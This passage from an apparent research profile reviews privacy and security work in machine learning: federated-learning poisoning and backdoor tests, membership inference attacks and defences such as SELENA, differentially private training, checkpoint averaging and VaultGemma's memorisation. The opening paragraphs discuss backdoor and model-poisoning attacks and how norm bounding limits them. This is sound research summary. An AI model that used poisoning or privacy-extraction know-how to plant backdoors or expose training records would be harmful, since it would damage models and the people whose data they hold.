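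Independent support came in March 2026. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a testing framework called TFLlib and used it to rerun well-known attacks on images, text and tables. They simulated clients that differed in computing power and connection quality as well as in data. Under these conditions, the attacks were less stable and more dependent on the dataset. Several that had looked consistently strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal performance, which would make a backdoor easier to notice. The researchers concluded that idealised tests often overstate the risk.

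They also criticise studies that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. In their example, a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, and someone would have to compromise 71 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four attackers in a round. However, they justify assuming a small share of attackers with the same argument about cost as the 2022 study, so their results do not independently confirm its limits.

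Chen and colleagues also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that only three list a robust aggregation rule among their security features, while 12 support differential privacy. In federated learning, differential privacy usually involves limiting the length of each client's update before adding noise, so a system built to protect privacy may already have norm bounding. Norm bounding protects against model poisoning only if the server enforces the limit, because an attacker who controls a client can ignore a limit that the client applies to itself.

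## Privacy research, from UMass Amherst to Google

Unlike poisoning, which changes what a model learns, a privacy attack examines the finished model for information about the people whose data it was trained on. Shejwalkar has worked on defences against privacy attacks since 2019.

### How a model gives away its training records

In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can tell that a person's record was used learns that the person was a patient there.

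The attack works because training raises a model's confidence in the right answer more for training records than for new ones, and a large network can fit details peculiar to single training records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, trained a network on 10,000 Texas hospital records to predict each patient's treatment. It got every training record right, but only 48.7% of new ones. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the network was right would be correct about all the members and 51.3% of the others, or about 76% of an equal mix, where random guessing gives 50%. A stronger attack, which also examined the network's parameters, reached 84%.

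### Training on another model's answers

In that paper's defence, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2021, the released model is never trained on the private records. The owner first trains an ordinary, unprotected model on the private data, then uses it to label similar unlabelled records from outside the private set. Each label is a full list of probabilities, such as 90% for one treatment and 4% for another. Finally, the owner trains a new model on only these labelled records and releases it.

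The choice of unlabelled records affects both the accuracy and the privacy of the released model. If the unprotected model is almost certain of an answer, removing one private record from its training would hardly change that answer, so the answer reveals little about the record. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr derived this rule with some approximations and tested it on Purchase, the set of shopping records. Records whose labels the unprotected model was less certain of made the released model more accurate but also easier to attack.

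The main comparison was with adversarial regularisation, which trains a model alongside a simulated attacker and penalises the model whenever the attacker succeeds. Each table cell gives the model's accuracy on new records, then the accuracy of an attacker who can read the model's parameters and already knows half of its training data.

| Dataset | No defence (%) | Adversarial regularisation (%) | Training on another model's labels (%) |
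|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 76.0 / 77.1 | 56.5 / 55.8 | 74.1 / 55.3 |
| Texas hospital records | 48.7 / 84.0 | 33.5 / 58.2 | 48.6 / 55.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 67.5 / 77.9 | 53.4 / 51.9 | 65.0 / 51.3 |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 65.5 / 82.3 | 33.9 / 54.2 | 65.3 / 54.7 |

Both defences brought the attacker's accuracy close to that of random guessing, but the new one lowered the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points in these tests, while adversarial regularisation lowered it by between 14 and 32. Differentially private training did no better than adversarial regularisation on CIFAR10. The model's accuracy was 52.2% when the attacker's was 51.7%.

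The method requires extra data, and in these tests the owner needed as many unlabelled records as private ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried artificial images from a generator they had trained on the private set. With those, the best accuracy on CIFAR10 was 57.5%, down from 65.0%.

### Doing without the extra data

*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) introduced SELENA, a defence that does not require spare records to label. A hospital, for example, may have none. Princeton researchers led the work, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2022, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr were among the co-authors.

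SELENA trains 25 models, each on about 60% of the private data, so that each record is left out of the training data for ten of them. When someone queries a training record, the system averages the predictions of those ten models. For any other record, it picks a training record at random and uses the ten models trained without that one. Either way, the prediction comes from models that did not train on the queried record. Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who queries a record once, directly, can do no better than guess whether it was in the training data.

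An attacker can get around this by adding a little noise to a training record. The noise hides the match, so the system may answer with models that trained on the original. Submitting the same record repeatedly also works, because the system always uses the same ten models for a training record but varies them for other records. SELENA therefore has a second stage, in which the owner queries the 25 models once on each training record, trains a new model on the same records with those answers as labels, and releases only the new model.

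The next table also lists the model's accuracy and then the attacker's, but here the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The networks are different too, so the figures can't be compared with those in the earlier table. MemGuard is a defence that adds noise to a model's output probabilities without changing its top answer.

| Dataset | No defence (%) | MemGuard (%) | Adversarial regularisation (%) | SELENA (%) |
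|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 83.2 / 67.3 | 83.2 / 65.8 | 78.5 / 57.4 | 79.3 / 54.3 |
| Texas hospital records | 52.3 / 66.0 | 52.3 / 64.7 | 45.6 / 60.5 | 52.6 / 55.1 |
| CIFAR100 | 77.0 / 74.8 | 77.0 / 69.9 | 71.5 / 59.0 | 74.6 / 58.3 |

MemGuard hardly helped, because some attacks use only the model's top prediction. SELENA did better than adversarial regularisation on every measure, though on CIFAR100 the attacker's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Training with SELENA on CIFAR100 took 29.6 hours on one processor, compared with 1.8 hours without a defence.

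### What an average attack score hides

An attack accuracy of 55% could mean that the attacker does slightly better than guessing on every record, or that the attacker is certain about one record in ten and guesses the rest. The second case would be a serious loss of privacy for the people in that tenth.

Later researchers found that the risk is indeed uneven. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested the AAAI paper's approach, which trains one model on another's answers, against a stronger attack. The attacker trains many models with and without a given record, and checks which group the released model resembles. The approach lowered the attacker's accuracy on average, but by less than eight percentage points for the least protected 5% of CIFAR10 images. The private data had left traces in the first model's answers about other images. Jagielski and colleagues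 could tell with 73% accuracy whether one photograph of a red parrot had been in the private set, using only the answers to ten other images. Only two of those images showed birds, and most of the rest had similar red hues.

They did not apply Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's rule for choosing easily labelled records, which might have reduced the leak. But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had not applied it to CIFAR10 either, because the dataset had too few records to choose from.

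*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested SELENA and four other defences on the most vulnerable records, with attacks adapted to each defence. The five leaked about ten times as much as the usual tests had suggested. Differentially private training, tuned to similar accuracy, protected those records better than any of them. Aerni and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for comparing new defences with poorly tuned private training. The AAAI comparison has the same weakness. Its privately trained model scored 52.2% on CIFAR10, whereas the baseline in Shejwalkar's later work at Google scored 77.2% under a far stricter privacy limit, though with a better network and twice as many images.

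### What differential privacy guarantees

A defence that has passed tests may still fail against a new attack. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds for every attack and every record. Take a training procedure *M* and two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. For any set *S* of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

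ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker wrongly names 0.1% of outsiders as members. At ε = 1, that attacker can correctly name at most about 0.27% of the real members. At ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula no longer usefully limits this attacker. Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that their version had no meaningful guarantee, which made it in effect another tested defence.

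The usual method modifies ordinary training. At each step, the trainer takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on that example. To limit how much one example can contribute, the trainer shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, much as norm bounding does with a client's update. The trainer adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the length limit, and updates the model. Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, and training stops when the budget runs out.

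### Recycling Scraps

The noise makes the model's accuracy fluctuate from step to step, so the accuracy of the last version depends partly on luck. Training pipelines still usually keep that version and discard the earlier checkpoints. In the project that began with the 2022 internship, Shejwalkar and colleagues combined the checkpoints instead. The work appeared in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2025.

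Combining the checkpoints, for example by averaging them, does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Last Iterate Advantage* that the standard analysis in effect assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model. That assumption is often unrealistic, but it means the guarantee already covers all the checkpoints. Differential privacy also holds after any further computation that does not use the private data again.

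Shejwalkar and colleagues tried two ways of averaging the parameters. One is a moving average, in which older checkpoints count for less and less. The other, tail averaging, gives equal weight to the last *k* checkpoints:

θ(average) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / *k*

The trainer can average checkpoints once, after training, or throughout training, with each new step starting from the average instead of the latest checkpoint. The team also tried keeping the checkpoints separate and combining their predictions by averaging or majority vote.

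Tail averaging throughout training gave the highest accuracy on all three public datasets. The table compares it with the last checkpoint alone and with a moving average that other researchers had already used in private training.

| Dataset | ε | Last checkpoint (%) | Earlier moving average (%) | Tail averaging throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 18.9 | 23.41 | 23.55 | 23.90 |
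| Stack Overflow | 8.2 | 22.28 | 22.42 | 22.74 |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 77.18 | 79.16 | 79.96 |
| CIFAR10 | 1 | 52.83 | 56.00 | 57.51 |
| CIFAR100 | 8 | 80.81 | 80.88 | 81.54 |
| CIFAR100 | 1 | 75.51 | 75.13 | 76.18 |

The Stack Overflow task was to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, in simulated federated learning with 100 users per round. The privacy guarantee for this task covers everything a user has written, while the guarantees for the other tasks cover single images.

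The improvement over the older moving average was modest, between 0.3 and 1.5 points. On Stack Overflow, tail averaging added 0.74 points even without any privacy noise, so cancelling that noise is not its only benefit there. Results also varied less between runs. On CIFAR10 at ε = 1, the spread fell from 2.17 points to 0.31.

Averaging helped most when the training data changed over time, as it might if phones in different time zones took part at different times of day. The team simulated this by alternating between two halves of each dataset. On CIFAR10 at ε = 8, accuracy rose from 60.7% for the last checkpoint to 79.2% with tail averaging. The older moving average again achieved most of the gain, reaching 78.0%.

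The team also used Google's advertising data to predict whether a click on an ad would lead to a result such as a purchase. At ε = 6, averaging the predictions of recent checkpoints reduced the error measure by 0.54% and its variation between runs by 62.6%. The team notes that even a 0.1% improvement can affect ad revenue. The data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

The claim of no extra privacy loss ignores the need to choose *k* or the weights of the moving average. Trying several values on private data causes further privacy loss. Like earlier researchers, the team ignored this in the experiments, but it did estimate the loss for the moving average. Ordinary tuning raises a nominal ε of 1 to 2.62, and tuning the average as well raises it to 2.98. Averaging therefore adds little privacy loss, but the true guarantee is much weaker than the nominal one with or without averaging.

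### Estimating the uncertainty that noise causes

If the owner trained the same model again with fresh noise, some of its predictions would change. A doctor who relies on such a model would want to know which ones. The direct way to find out is to train it many times and compare the results, but each run takes more computation and uses more of the privacy budget.

Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed treating the last checkpoints of a single run as if they came from separate runs. If a prediction varies between checkpoints, the noise probably affects it. But neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so their predictions vary too little. The team proved that this error shrinks exponentially as training runs longer before the first checkpoint and as the gaps between checkpoints grow. However, the proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks do not have.

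For neural networks, the team compared the checkpoint estimates with those from up to 100 separate runs. The separate runs gave uncertainty ranges up to twice as wide on Stack Overflow and up to four times as wide on CIFAR10. The checkpoint estimate is therefore a lower bound on the uncertainty. It helps identify clearly unreliable predictions, but a user who treated it as the full uncertainty would trust too many of the others.

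### Publications since joining Google

In January 2026, Shejwalkar's dblp entry listed five papers from 2024 and 2025. Only two are about privacy, *Recycling Scraps* and *Quantifying Unintended Memorization in BEST-RQ ASR Encoders*. The latter, written with Om Thakkar and Arun Narayanan for Interspeech 2024, studies how much speech-recognition models memorize particular recordings from their training data. Two papers from 2025 are about the safety of models that take audio as input. One is *Rebellion*, and the other, by Jaechul Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, examines how robust the safety training of audio language models is. The fifth is the survey of defences in federated learning.

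Based on this record, Shejwalkar's research at Google has been on private learning and, more recently, on the safety of audio models. The record does not show a role in federated learning there. The survey continued a collaboration from Amherst, and the federated part of *Recycling Scraps* was a simulation that began during the internship.

### A language model with private training from the start

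*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent test of private training at Google, a language model with a billion parameters. Shejwalkar is not among the contributors, although the acknowledgements include Kairouz and Ramage. Developers often apply differential privacy only when they adapt a finished model to a new task, which leaves the original training data unprotected. The VaultGemma team applied it from the beginning of training, with ε = 2.

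Training with privacy protection made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored 39.8%. The team estimates that VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some.

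In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test on passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. In one case, VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that a model could hardly guess. The researchers also asked for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 answers matched real people, but without access to the training data, the researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised those details.

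These results are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, which covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time and counts repeated sequences separately. At ε = 2, adding or removing one sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from the small allowance δ. For five copies of the same sequence, the limit is about 22,000. Someone whose address appears on five web pages therefore gets much weaker protection than someone whose address appears on one.
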